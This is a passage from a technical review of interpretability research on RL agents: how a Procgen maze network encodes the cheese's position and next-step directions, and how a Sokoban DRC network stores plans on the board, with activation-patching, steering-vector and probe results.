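Brown and Young combined 100 episodes for each pair of objects, which would average out most effects of distance and position. Their single score per object therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the mouse's pursuit of cheese depends on where the cheese is. Their results concern which object an agent seeks, while those of Mini and colleagues also concern where it will go for that object.

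### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

To find where the network stores the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around the maze and visually inspected the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network. In eleven of them, a patch of activity moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values at the cheese and mostly slightly negative ones elsewhere. Setting all of channel 55 to zero slightly weakened the mouse's tendency to seek cheese and had no other visible effect.

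The team then tested whether these channels depend only on the cheese's absolute position in the picture. They replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze, a technique called activation patching. If the channels do depend only on that position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different.

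Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11 percent of cases. The channels therefore mainly convey the cheese's position, but the changes in the second test suggest that they also convey something else.

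The result was less clear when the researchers measured how much the insertion changed the action probabilities on average across all the open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered only when the cheese-tracking channels were replaced. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels disturbed the network more than replacing the others. Turner thought the results were somewhat weaker than the hypothesis would suggest. The team suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behavior, and pointed out that an average over all squares can hide a large change at a few important ones.

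### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, changing the location it encodes should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation. The channel's cells correspond only approximately to maze squares, because 16 cells cover the width of 25 squares.

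The researchers also replaced the whole channel with an artificial one that had a high value at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. This redirected the mouse about as well and made the real cheese slightly less attractive. The negative values therefore don't seem to carry much information that matters for behavior.

To measure success across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and made each open square the target in turn. They then calculated the normalized path probability,

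P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^{1/t},

where s₀ is the starting square, s₁ to s_{t−1} are the other squares on the way to the target, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the edited network takes the correct step from square s_i. The exponent turns the product into a typical probability per step, so that long and short paths are comparable.

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a smaller change of +1.0 in each. Over a ten-step path, this difference roughly doubles the chance of walking to the target without a wrong or wasted move, from 1.3 percent to 2.6 percent. The mouse can still arrive after a few mistakes, so its chance of eventually reaching the target is higher than these figures.

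Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits made the mouse more likely to take the path to the target no matter how far the target was from the route to the top-right corner, but they were less successful for targets farther from that route. A team member roughly estimated that, in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent of the time for the bottom-right one.

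### Two steering vectors

The researchers also changed the whole layer at once with steering vectors. To compute a cheese vector, they ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations no matter where the mouse was in the maze.

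Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the step toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random vectors of similar size made the mouse's movements partly incoherent, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the layer. Adding the cheese vector instead did almost nothing.

Turner had first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would have little effect because the network already detects the cheese.

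If this explanation is right, the vector should also work in other mazes with cheese at the same place in the picture. It did, and it often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares from that place. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few it did not.

Turner, in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), describes a second vector, which attracts the mouse to the top-right corner. Turner edited a maze so that its open squares reached farther toward the top right of the picture, and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the edited one. The mouse was again at its starting square in both runs. (The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but its appendix agrees with Turner.)

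Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had little effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Very large multiples of the vector made the mouse's behavior meaningless.

One reader suggested that the top-right vector makes the network detect an open path to the corner, without changing how strongly the corner attracts it. This would explain why subtracting the vector does little in mazes that have no such path. Turner couldn't explain the asymmetry of either vector. The asymmetry may not be universal, because adding the cheese vector made a sister network, trained with a 6 × 6 region, seek the cheese more in one maze. Subtracting the cheese vector worked in every sister network that went out of its way for cheese, though the result for the 2 × 2 network was ambiguous.

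### What happens to the target when the mouse moves

Mini and colleagues compared the cheese's position in the picture with other features of the maze, such as its walls, but not with the cheese's offset from the mouse. Any conclusion about frames of reference is therefore an inference from their results. Their edits are still a useful test, because a fixed edit has different consequences in the two frames once the mouse moves.

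Suppose an experimenter makes an edit for a target g while the mouse is at its starting square s₀, and leaves the edit in place. When the mouse reaches square s_i, the edit points to

g with a map-level code, and

s_i + (g − s₀) with an agent-centered code.

The two targets differ by s_i − s₀, the mouse's displacement from its start. If the mouse starts at column 2, row 3 and the target is at column 6, row 5, both codes initially point to the same square. If the corridor then leads the mouse past the target to column 7, row 5, a map-level code still points to column 6, row 5, so the mouse should turn back left. An agent-centered code still means "four right, two up", which is now column 11, row 7, so the mouse should keep going right.

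The path probability comes close to testing this, because it uses the same edit at every square on the way to the target. If the code were agent-centered, the edited network should do badly on paths that turn back toward the target. But the measure doesn't include whether the mouse stops at the target. The mouse also always starts in the bottom-left corner, so an agent-centered edit for most targets would amount to a constant push up and to the right. The mouse already tends to go that way, and the edits work best for targets near that route. A high average is therefore weaker evidence for a map-level code than it seems. Separate scores for leftward and downward steps would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

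The cheese vector is a better test. Let h(c, a) be the layer's activations with the cheese at c and the mouse at a, and suppose for simplicity that the contributions of the cheese, the mouse and the walls add up. With a map-level code, the cheese contributes M(c), which doesn't depend on the mouse's position. The cheese vector is then M(c), and subtracting it removes the cheese's contribution wherever the mouse is.

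With an agent-centered code, the cheese contributes O(c − a), which depends on its offset from the mouse. The vector computed at the start is O(c − s₀). Subtracting it when the mouse is at a leaves

O(c − a) − O(c − s₀),

which is zero only if the mouse is back at the start. In the example, the vector would remove "four right, two up". Once the mouse had moved two squares to the right, the layer would contain "two right, two up", and the vector would leave that in place. The mouse should then still be able to find the cheese, although the incorrect subtraction might confuse it.

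The researchers computed the vector with the mouse at the start, then subtracted that same vector wherever the mouse was. This suppressed the pursuit of cheese at most decision squares, which fits a map-level code. The vector covers all 128 channels, so the result applies to the whole layer, and any agent-centered code for the cheese there must have had little influence in most of these mazes.

The insertion experiment supports the same conclusion. The team saved the eleven channels' activations from one run on the second maze and inserted them for every mouse position in the first maze.

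| Intervention | Prediction for a map-level code | Prediction for an agent-centered code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert activations from a maze with cheese in the same place | Little change wherever the mouse is | Errors wherever the saved offset is wrong | Most likely move changes at 11% of decision squares, against 40% with the cheese elsewhere |
| Keep one activation in channel 55 high | Mouse approaches the target from any side | Mouse keeps heading in one direction | Mouse often reaches the target, but less often far from the route to the corner |
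| Subtract the cheese vector computed at the start | Cheese loses its effect everywhere | Cheese loses its effect only near the start | Cheese loses its effect at most decision squares |

The cheese vector's success in other mazes is weaker evidence about whether the network represents the cheese's position relative to the mouse or to the map. In mazes of the same size, the mouse starts at the same place in the picture, so cheese in the same place also has the same offset from the start.

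The evidence is mixed on whether the top-right vector represents a place in the picture or directions to move. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse sometimes went competently to the middle of the larger maze. The filler wall puts a small maze's top-right corner near the center of the picture, so the vector seems to have represented a place in the picture. But in another maze, the effect looked more like an instruction to go up and then right.

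The network's structure also makes a map-level code likely at this depth. A pixel in the middle of the picture can influence only 10 × 10 of the 256 cells in each channel. If the mouse and the cheese are more than about 15 maze squares apart in either direction, no cell can receive information about both, so the layer cannot represent the offset between them. At shorter distances it could. The eleven channels are not a representative sample of the layer, because the researchers chose them for activity that visibly followed the cheese across the picture, as a map-level code would. An agent-centered code spread over the other 117 channels would have been much harder to notice.

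The evidence therefore suggests that the middle of this network contains a map-level code for the cheese's position, and the cheese vector is the best evidence for this. Later layers must still combine this code with the mouse's position. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examines components of the same network that push for individual moves.

A more direct experiment would insert activations from a maze where the cheese has the same offset from the mouse but a different place in the picture, then activations from a maze where it has the same place but a different offset, and compare the results. Repeating this at every layer would show where the network changes from one code to the other. The team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and chose this layer because its results looked interesting. An agent-centered code would explain why the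 vector worked less well in later layers, but not failures in earlier ones, because at the level of pixels, subtracting the cheese erases it from the picture.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on their online post asked why they didn't simply call it a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the network's information about the cheese's position but not the network's goal, and editing the channel appears to do the same.

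Grietzer replied that several channels contain the cheese's position, but each seems to start its own computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had a similar effect to editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

Turner added that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which is the cheese if there is any. By this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to change the motivation. Turner also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually.

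The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would work for more capable systems. If an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to tell which false belief would make it put the red balls in the blue basket or pet all the cats. Editing the part of the agent that evaluates outcomes, if such a part exists, might control it more reliably. The team conceded that redirecting an advanced AI in this way was probably impractical. They mainly wanted to understand how training forms motivations, so that people can design training to produce the goals they intend.

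Another reader thought that subtracting the cheese vector simply stops the network from detecting the cheese. This reader expected the method to work at any layer that is still processing the image, and to fail at layers where planning has begun.

The experiments mostly support calling the channels a belief, at least in the sense that the channels supply a position for other parts of the network to use. If the channels instead set the strength of the motivation, adding the cheese vector should have made the mouse more eager to reach the cheese, but it didn't in the main network. The edits also changed where the cheese seemed to be without removing the mouse's preference for cheese near the top-right corner. The mouse often ignores real cheese far from that corner, and it also ignored the false cheese when Mini and colleagues inserted activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner.

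That preference requires information about where the cheese is on the map. An offset from the mouse, such as "four right, two up", doesn't show whether the cheese is near the corner unless the network combines it with the mouse's position. With a map-level code, later layers can weight cheese differently depending on its location, and changing those weights would come closer to changing the network's preferences than editing the cheese's position in channel 55 does.

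## From the goal's position to the next move in Procgen networks

The maze network's later layers have to turn the map-level code for the cheese's position into a move that suits the mouse's position and the walls around it. The evidence about this step comes mainly from two online posts about the same network that Mini and colleagues edited.

### Channels that mean "go up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* uses two mazes that differ in a single wall. In one, the path to the cheese begins with a step up, and in the other, with a step to the right. An activation is a candidate for encoding this difference if it changes much more between the two mazes than it usually varies across random mazes. An activation that is the same in both cannot encode it.

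The strongest candidate was channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, whose output goes directly to the fully connected layers. The author summed this channel's values, none of which can be negative, for both mazes in each of four orientations a quarter turn apart. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two of these eight mazes where the path to the cheese began with a step up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

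The author used the same comparison to label nine more channels. Some seem to stand for one direction, such as channel 73 for "right" and channel 123 for "down", and others for two, such as channel 21 for "down or left". The author checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other eight labels are based on eight closely related pictures.

### A direction at the mouse or at every square

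A "go up" channel could mark every square from which the path to the goal begins with a step up. Later layers would then have to look up the channel's value at the mouse's square, much as Value Iteration Networks look up action values at the agent's position. Alternatively, the channel could be active only at the mouse's square, in which case earlier layers would already have done this lookup.

The sum over all squares distinguishes a channel that marks every square where "up" is the correct move from one that is active only at the mouse. Let A(x) be the channel's value at square x and S = Σ_x A(x). In the first case, S counts the marked squares, so it stays the same when only the mouse moves. In the second, S is high when the mouse should go up and low otherwise.

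The results support the second possibility. The author put the mouse on random squares of random 25 × 25 mazes, with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the sum was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly went up from the mouse's square. A count of arrows across the whole maze could not predict this so reliably. The author also found high values in the channel only around the mouse.

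That observation appears in a footnote, without pictures or measurements. The grid is also coarse, since the last layer has 8 × 8 cells and each covers about 3 × 3 maze squares. Still, the observation agrees with the behavior of the sums. The channel's meaning is therefore agent-centered, since "up" refers to a step from wherever the mouse is. The active cell also shows roughly where the mouse is on the map, but the fully connected layers can extract the direction without this by giving every cell of the channel a similar weight.

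"Go up" contains much less information than an offset such as "four right, two up". It omits the distance to the cheese and gives only the first step along the corridors, which may lead away from the cheese. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network that plays Sokoban has comparable channels, which reduce a stored plan to the next action at the agent's square.

### When the channels point to the wrong place

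The author then placed the mouse on decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and kept only cases where the channel's sum exceeded 30. The table shows the percentage of these cases by what the channel's direction led to and whether the mouse followed it.

| Channel and cheese position | Leads to cheese, mouse follows | Leads to corner, mouse follows | Mouse does not follow |
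|---|---|---|---|
| 121 ("up"), cheese in top-right region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 121 ("up"), cheese elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.9% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese in top-right region | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 2% |

When the cheese is in its training region, the channels point to it even where the corner lies in another direction, so they don't simply point to the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, they point to the corner about twice as often as to the cheese, and the mouse still follows them in at least 95 percent of cases. The author warns that part of this difference may come from distance, because decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

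High values in channel 121 always pointed toward either the cheese or the corner. A decision square can have other exits, such as a dead end or the way back, so a general preference for moving up would sometimes have pointed to one of those.

The author concludes that goal misgeneralization may be traceable to particular channels. The table supports the narrower claim that the error is already present when the signal reaches the fully connected layers, since those layers respond to a strong "up" signal in much the same way in both kinds of maze. The error could have arisen in any earlier layer. Channel 121 is so close to the output that almost any mistake about direction would show up there.

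To test whether the channel influences the mouse, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so the mouse rarely needed to go up. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent without the edit. The edit helped in 15.7 percent of mazes and hurt in 3.5 percent. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up. But weakening an upward push would help in these mazes whatever caused the push, and the mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half of them. It would be useful to try the same edit with the cheese in the top-left corner, where the edit should do harm.

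In one of the original mazes, the author also zeroed 16 important channels at once. The mouse's preferred moves changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese. The author considers this a poor test because some of these channels are never near zero in normal use (channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55). Still, the result suggests that many channels share information about direction.

The author hypothesizes that some components push the agent toward the cheese, others push it toward the corner, and the last layers add up the pushes. This leaves open why any components respond to the path to the corner. The author's "wild guess" is that training first produced a habit of going to the corner, then taught the network to pursue cheese, and ended before the old habit had disappeared.

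More recent research by Brown and Young makes this guess more plausible but doesn't test it. They found that when two successive goals shared a feature, such as color, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. The cheese was near the top-right corner in every training maze, so an early preference for the corner could have slowed learning about the cheese in a similar way. However, Brown and Young measured only behavior, and they studied colors and shapes in two separate training stages, while the maze network learned about a place in a single stage. Saved copies of the maze network from different points in training could test the guess directly by showing whether channel 121 pointed to the corner before it pointed to the cheese.

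The channels may also depend on how the program builds its mazes. The author noticed that, counting from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. An open square with one odd coordinate therefore has exactly two exits, either up and down or left and right. The author wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since built a version of the corner task that places wall blocks at random, and networks trained on it could be used to test this.

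### What probes find at each depth

*Exploring shard like behavior* traces information about the cheese through the network, layer by layer. The post tests an idea from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active only in certain contexts. Its author expected that only nearby cheese would affect the mouse, and that late layers would lose information about distant cheese.

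The first expectation held in empty 15 × 15 mazes with no inner walls. Adding cheese in a corner or near the middle clearly changed the mouse's preferred moves close to the cheese and barely changed them far away. Without cheese, the mouse preferred the top-right corner when it was near an edge or another corner, but had no clear preference in the middle of the room.

The second expectation was wrong. Logistic regression probes detected whether a maze contained cheese with perfect accuracy in most layers, and with 90 percent accuracy at the policy head, which produces the action probabilities. Information about the cheese is therefore still present near the output even when it hardly affects the choice of move. The accuracy in the early layers is little evidence of what the network learned, because the cheese is visible in the picture.

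The author also limited how many activations each probe could use. A probe needed more than 100 activations to detect accurately in the network's first residual block, but only one in the first residual block of the second group, where Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels. The author takes this as a sign of increasing abstraction, but the larger window that each cell responds to in the later layer may be enough to explain it. At the end of the first group, the window is about 20 pixels wide, or eight maze squares, so no cell can cover a 15 × 15 maze. In the later layer, it is about 45 pixels wide, just enough for a central cell to cover a whole 15 × 15 maze, but not a 25 × 25 one.

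A further set of probes estimated the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. This quantity bears directly on the frame of reference, because a linear probe cannot obtain it by subtracting one position from another. If a layer marks the mouse and the cheese separately, a linear probe can only add a score for the cheese's position c to a score for the mouse's position a:

estimate = f(c) + h(a).

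Moving the cheese one square to the right increases its distance from the mouse if the mouse is on its left and reduces it if the mouse is on its right. Adding a fixed score for the cheese's position to a fixed score for the mouse's position can't capture this. For positions spread evenly over a square area, the best such sum explains only about a quarter of the variance in distance.

The probes did poorly in the early layers, as expected if those layers mark the two objects separately. In the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, R² reached 0.98 with 10,000 activations. If the regression was linear and not overfitted, this layer already combines the two positions in small, empty mazes. This is compatible with the map-level code there, because the mouse and the cheese in a 15 × 15 maze are usually close enough for one cell to respond to both. The probes don't show that the network uses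 the distance, and subtracting a fixed cheese vector at this layer worked even though the mouse had moved. One layer can therefore hold both a map-level code that strongly affects behavior and an agent-centered quantity that may not affect it.

The distance was easiest to read in the first residual block of the third group, where even the estimate from a single activation was noticeably better than in other layers. Accuracy dropped sharply at the policy head, as we would expect if that layer mainly holds preferences among moves.

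### Where the mouse's position begins to matter

The same post contains an experiment that comes closer to locating the change of frame. Its author fixed the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. At each step, the author ran the network with and without the cheese and measured

D(a) = ‖h(c, a) − h(∅, a)‖ / √n,

where h(c, a) is a layer's activations with the cheese at c and the mouse at a, ∅ means no cheese, and n is the number of activations in the layer. If the layer has a purely map-level code, the cheese contributes the same activations wherever the mouse is, and D stays constant.

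In the early layers, D barely changed with the mouse's position. From the first residual block of the third group onward, D was larger when the mouse was near the cheese. The effect was strongest in the fully connected layer after the convolutions and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. In the third group of convolutions, between the cheese-tracking channels and the "go up" channel, the network thus seems to begin relating the cheese to the mouse in a way that matters for its output.

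However, the size of a difference doesn't show what it encodes. An agent-centered code with a different channel for each offset could give the same D at every distance. The fully connected layer also feeds the critic, and cheese next to the mouse means an immediate reward, so some of the peak may reflect the critic's estimate of future reward rather than the choice of move. The author suggests that this layer encodes the value of being near the cheese.

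The range of four squares probably doesn't apply to ordinary mazes. Training mazes never contain open rooms, and the bottom-left corner is as far as possible from where the network learned to find cheese. The author acknowledges that the study covers one network in unfamiliar situations and includes no causal test.

### What visual inspection adds

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same network mostly by eye. To make a layer with 64 or 128 channels readable, they grouped cells with similar activations across all channels and colored each group. In the first layer, they could relate every group to a feature of places on the map: the mouse, the cheese, a straight path or a corner.

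In the second convolutional layer, the area associated with the mouse had grown. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may be starting a flood fill, which would spread "mouse goes right" along one corridor and "mouse goes up" along another. This could explain how a direction at the mouse comes to depend on the walls. But each cell at this depth responds to a window only about nine pixels wide, so a signal from the mouse cannot have traveled as far as two maze squares. Ordinary blurring by the filters would look similar. The grouping largely broke down in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, and Trim and Grayston did not examine deeper layers.

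Labels based on visual inspection can also be unreliable. Trim and Grayston describe one set of channels as responding to the mouse, but in the caption they say the same channels identify the region around the cheese.

Their tests of behavior are easier to interpret. In a maze without cheese, the mouse went up with over 80 percent probability, which could reflect a habit of going up or an attempt to reach the corner. They then built a maze where the mouse could go up but had to step left first to reach the corner. It went left with 96 percent probability, so in this maze, at least, the network was following a path to a place. In another test, the mouse started in the top-right corner with a clear path to the cheese, yet it moved toward the cheese with less than 10 percent probability. This is evidence against the idea that the corner is a stop on the way to the cheese.

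### Several targets in Heist

The cheese is the only object worth reaching in the maze, but in Heist the agent needs several keys to reach a gem behind locks. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the locks as a sequence of blue, green and red, and notes that the colors of the walls and background vary between levels. A map of object positions is even less sufficient here, because the green key is in the same place before and after the agent opens the blue lock, but it becomes the next thing to fetch only afterward.

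A Heist network could keep all the objects in map-level channels and select among them later, or it could suppress everything except the current target early on. If it keeps them all, editing an early layer to add a false green key should have no effect until the agent needs that key. If it suppresses the others, some channel should follow the current target, and its activity should jump to a new location when the agent opens a lock.

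Behavior in a related game suggests that the selection can be crude. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into Keys and Chests, in which opening a chest earns the agent a reward and uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

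Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. Convolution plausibly explains this, because a filter that detects a key in the maze also detects one in the inventory display. The network then has to learn separately that keys in that corner are out of reach. The mistake is consistent with a map-level code for keys, but it doesn't show how the network turns a key's position into a move.

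Probing activations for the current target raises the same problem as probing for a position. The probe may infer the target from the picture, since the objects still in the maze largely reveal which one comes next. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements*, a linear probe on a PPO agent identified the next achievement 44.9 percent of the time in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. This is well above the 4.5 percent expected from uniform guessing, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing that achievement as a goal. The paper tested only performance in Heist, where its contrastive training method, which encourages agents to represent achievements, raised the score from 29.6 to 71.0.

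*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a direct attempt to find and change an agent's current goal in a small open-ended game outside Procgen. Probes on the agent's activations could predict its next goals, but so could baseline probes, because the visible surroundings and inventory often made the next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing a small share of the agent's weights worked better. *Searching for Goals*, an account of the same study, concludes that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that can be partly retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected.

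In the maze network, Mini and colleagues changed where the cheese seemed to be, but not the agent's pursuit of it. The later study tried to change which object the agent pursued, and no single direction in the activations controlled this. In Heist, an investigator could probably change where a key seemed to be but still have no way to make the agent pursue the gem before it has the keys.

### How the depth of the search changes the result

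The table brings together what researchers found at successive depths of the maze network.

| Part of the network | What researchers found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layers | Walls, corners, mouse and cheese at their places | Visual labeling by Trim and Grayston |
| Second group, first residual block | The cheese's place, and its distance from the mouse in small mazes | Edits by Mini and colleagues for the place, probes for the distance |
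| Third group, first residual block | Response to the cheese begins to depend on the mouse's position | Size of activation differences |
| Last convolutional layer | Direction of the next step, active around the mouse | Sums over channels, and zeroing of one channel |

The cheese-tracking channels in the middle layers mark the cheese even when the mouse is on its way to the corner, so someone who searched only those layers might mistake the cheese's position for the goal. Someone who searched only the last layer would find directions and might conclude that the network has reflexes and no goal. In training mazes, the label "the path to the cheese is up" for channel 121 would be correct in 99.5 percent of cases at decision squares, but with the cheese elsewhere it would be wrong in 61 percent of them.

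The effect of editing a channel also depends on its depth in the network. Adding a false cheese location to channel 55 gives the mouse a destination, whereas a high value in channel 121 would push the mouse up from every square. The late channels are therefore more useful for blocking a move than for choosing where the mouse ends up.

The computation that determines whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner probably lies between these two layers, but no one has yet connected the two lines of work there. An experimenter could move the false cheese in channel 55 from the training region to the far side of the maze and record when channel 121 stops pointing toward it. Repeating this with intermediate layers restored to their original values would narrow down where the preference for the corner arises.

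Almost all of this evidence comes from one network, and the evidence about its late layers comes only from the two posts. No one appears to have replicated the late-layer channel findings in 2025 or 2026. The 14 sister networks trained with other cheese regions already exist and could be used to do so. If the hypothesis is right, each should have its own "go up" channels, and these should keep pointing to the cheese over a wider area in networks trained with a larger region.

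## How a Sokoban network stores a plan on the board

Nobody has traced how the maze network turns its map-level code into a move, but researchers have worked out much of the equivalent computation in a Sokoban-playing network from its weights. The Sokoban network stores its plan as marks on the squares of the board and chooses a move by looking up the mark at the agent's own square.

### The game and the network

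A Sokoban player cannot pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks trained on Boxoban, a collection of levels that each have four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 playable squares. The network always sees the whole board from a fixed view, so map-level and agent-centered codes lead to different predictions.

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the network, called DRC for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of grids and whose updates are convolutions. The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. Every layer has 32 channels and keeps the board's full resolution, so each square has 96 activations, which carry over from one move to the next.

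At each tick, the network also computes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a combination of them back to every square. This lets information cross the board in one step instead of one square per convolution. After the last tick, the network flattens the top layer into a list and passes it to a fully connected layer, whose output it uses to compute the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

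After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of unseen levels. A version whose memory was a plain list instead of a grid solved 74 percent, which suggests that the grid suits this task. But a convolutional ResNet without memory solved 96 percent, so most of these levels don't require a stored plan.

### Reading a plan from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the activations at each square indicate what will happen there. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and labeled every square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label was "never" if the event would not happen. The researchers could assign the labels only after the network had finished the level, because they depend on its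 future moves.

The smallest probe reads the 32 activations of one layer at one square and uses the same 160 weights for every square, so it cannot convert between the two frames by itself. For comparison, some probes read a 3 × 3 patch around the square, and others read the raw observation instead of the network's activations.

The table shows the F1 score averaged over the five labels, so the four directions together count four times as much as the far more common "never" label.

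| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's route, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box routes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box routes, 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The larger patch doubled the scores on the raw observation but added only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores on the network's activations. The network therefore stores most of the information about a square's future at that square.

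The network uses a map-level code even for the agent's route. If the agent will enter the square at column 6, row 5 from the left, the network marks this at column 6, row 5, wherever the agent is now. An agent-centered plan might instead be a list of moves from the agent's current position, such as "right, right, up". Bush and colleagues looked for such a list with probes that read a whole layer and predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The whole-layer probes were linear, so the result doesn't rule out a list of moves in some other format.

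### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these marks, the researchers added a probe's weights for one label to the activations at a chosen square:

g′(x) = g(x) + w_k,

where g(x) is the list of activations at square x and w_k contains the probe's weights for label k. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. They added "never" to squares on the short route before every move. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

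| Edited layer | Agent's route | Same, random weights | Box's route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, with widely varying success rates, so the first-layer result for boxes is weak. The third-layer results are convincing. The "never" marks stayed on the same squares while the agent moved. If the code had been agent-centered, they would have referred to different places after each step, as would a fixed edit for the cheese in the maze.

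Bush and colleagues also gave the network levels with no agent on the board, and it still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. This counts against a plan stored relative to the agent, because these levels have no agent position to measure from. The network could conceivably measure from a fixed default position instead, but that would be a map-level code.

The evidence consists of a few pictured levels and covers the boxes' routes, not the agent's. In some of these levels, the plan disappeared after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why.

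In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own DRC(3,3), using some of the hardest Boxoban levels. Their probe for box directions identified over 90 percent of pushes 50 steps in advance. They also edited only the square of a box or the agent and counted how often this changed its next move. When they tried all three alternative directions, excluding those that would obviously get a box stuck, they succeeded in 82.5 percent of cases for boxes but only 20.7 percent for the agent.

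In the specially designed levels, by contrast, editing the agent's route worked better than editing a box's. One likely reason is that those levels let the agent walk to the boxes by either of two routes. In ordinary levels, many of the agent's moves are pushes, and the direction of a push depends on the plan for the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching any box. During these circles, the F1 score of the decoded box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to extend its plan. A map-level plan is well suited to this because the marks for the boxes can stay in place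 while the agent walks, whereas an agent-centered plan would have to shift at every step.

### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) shows that much of the plan can be read directly from individual channels, without using a probe to combine many activations. Its researchers examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and sorted them by hand.

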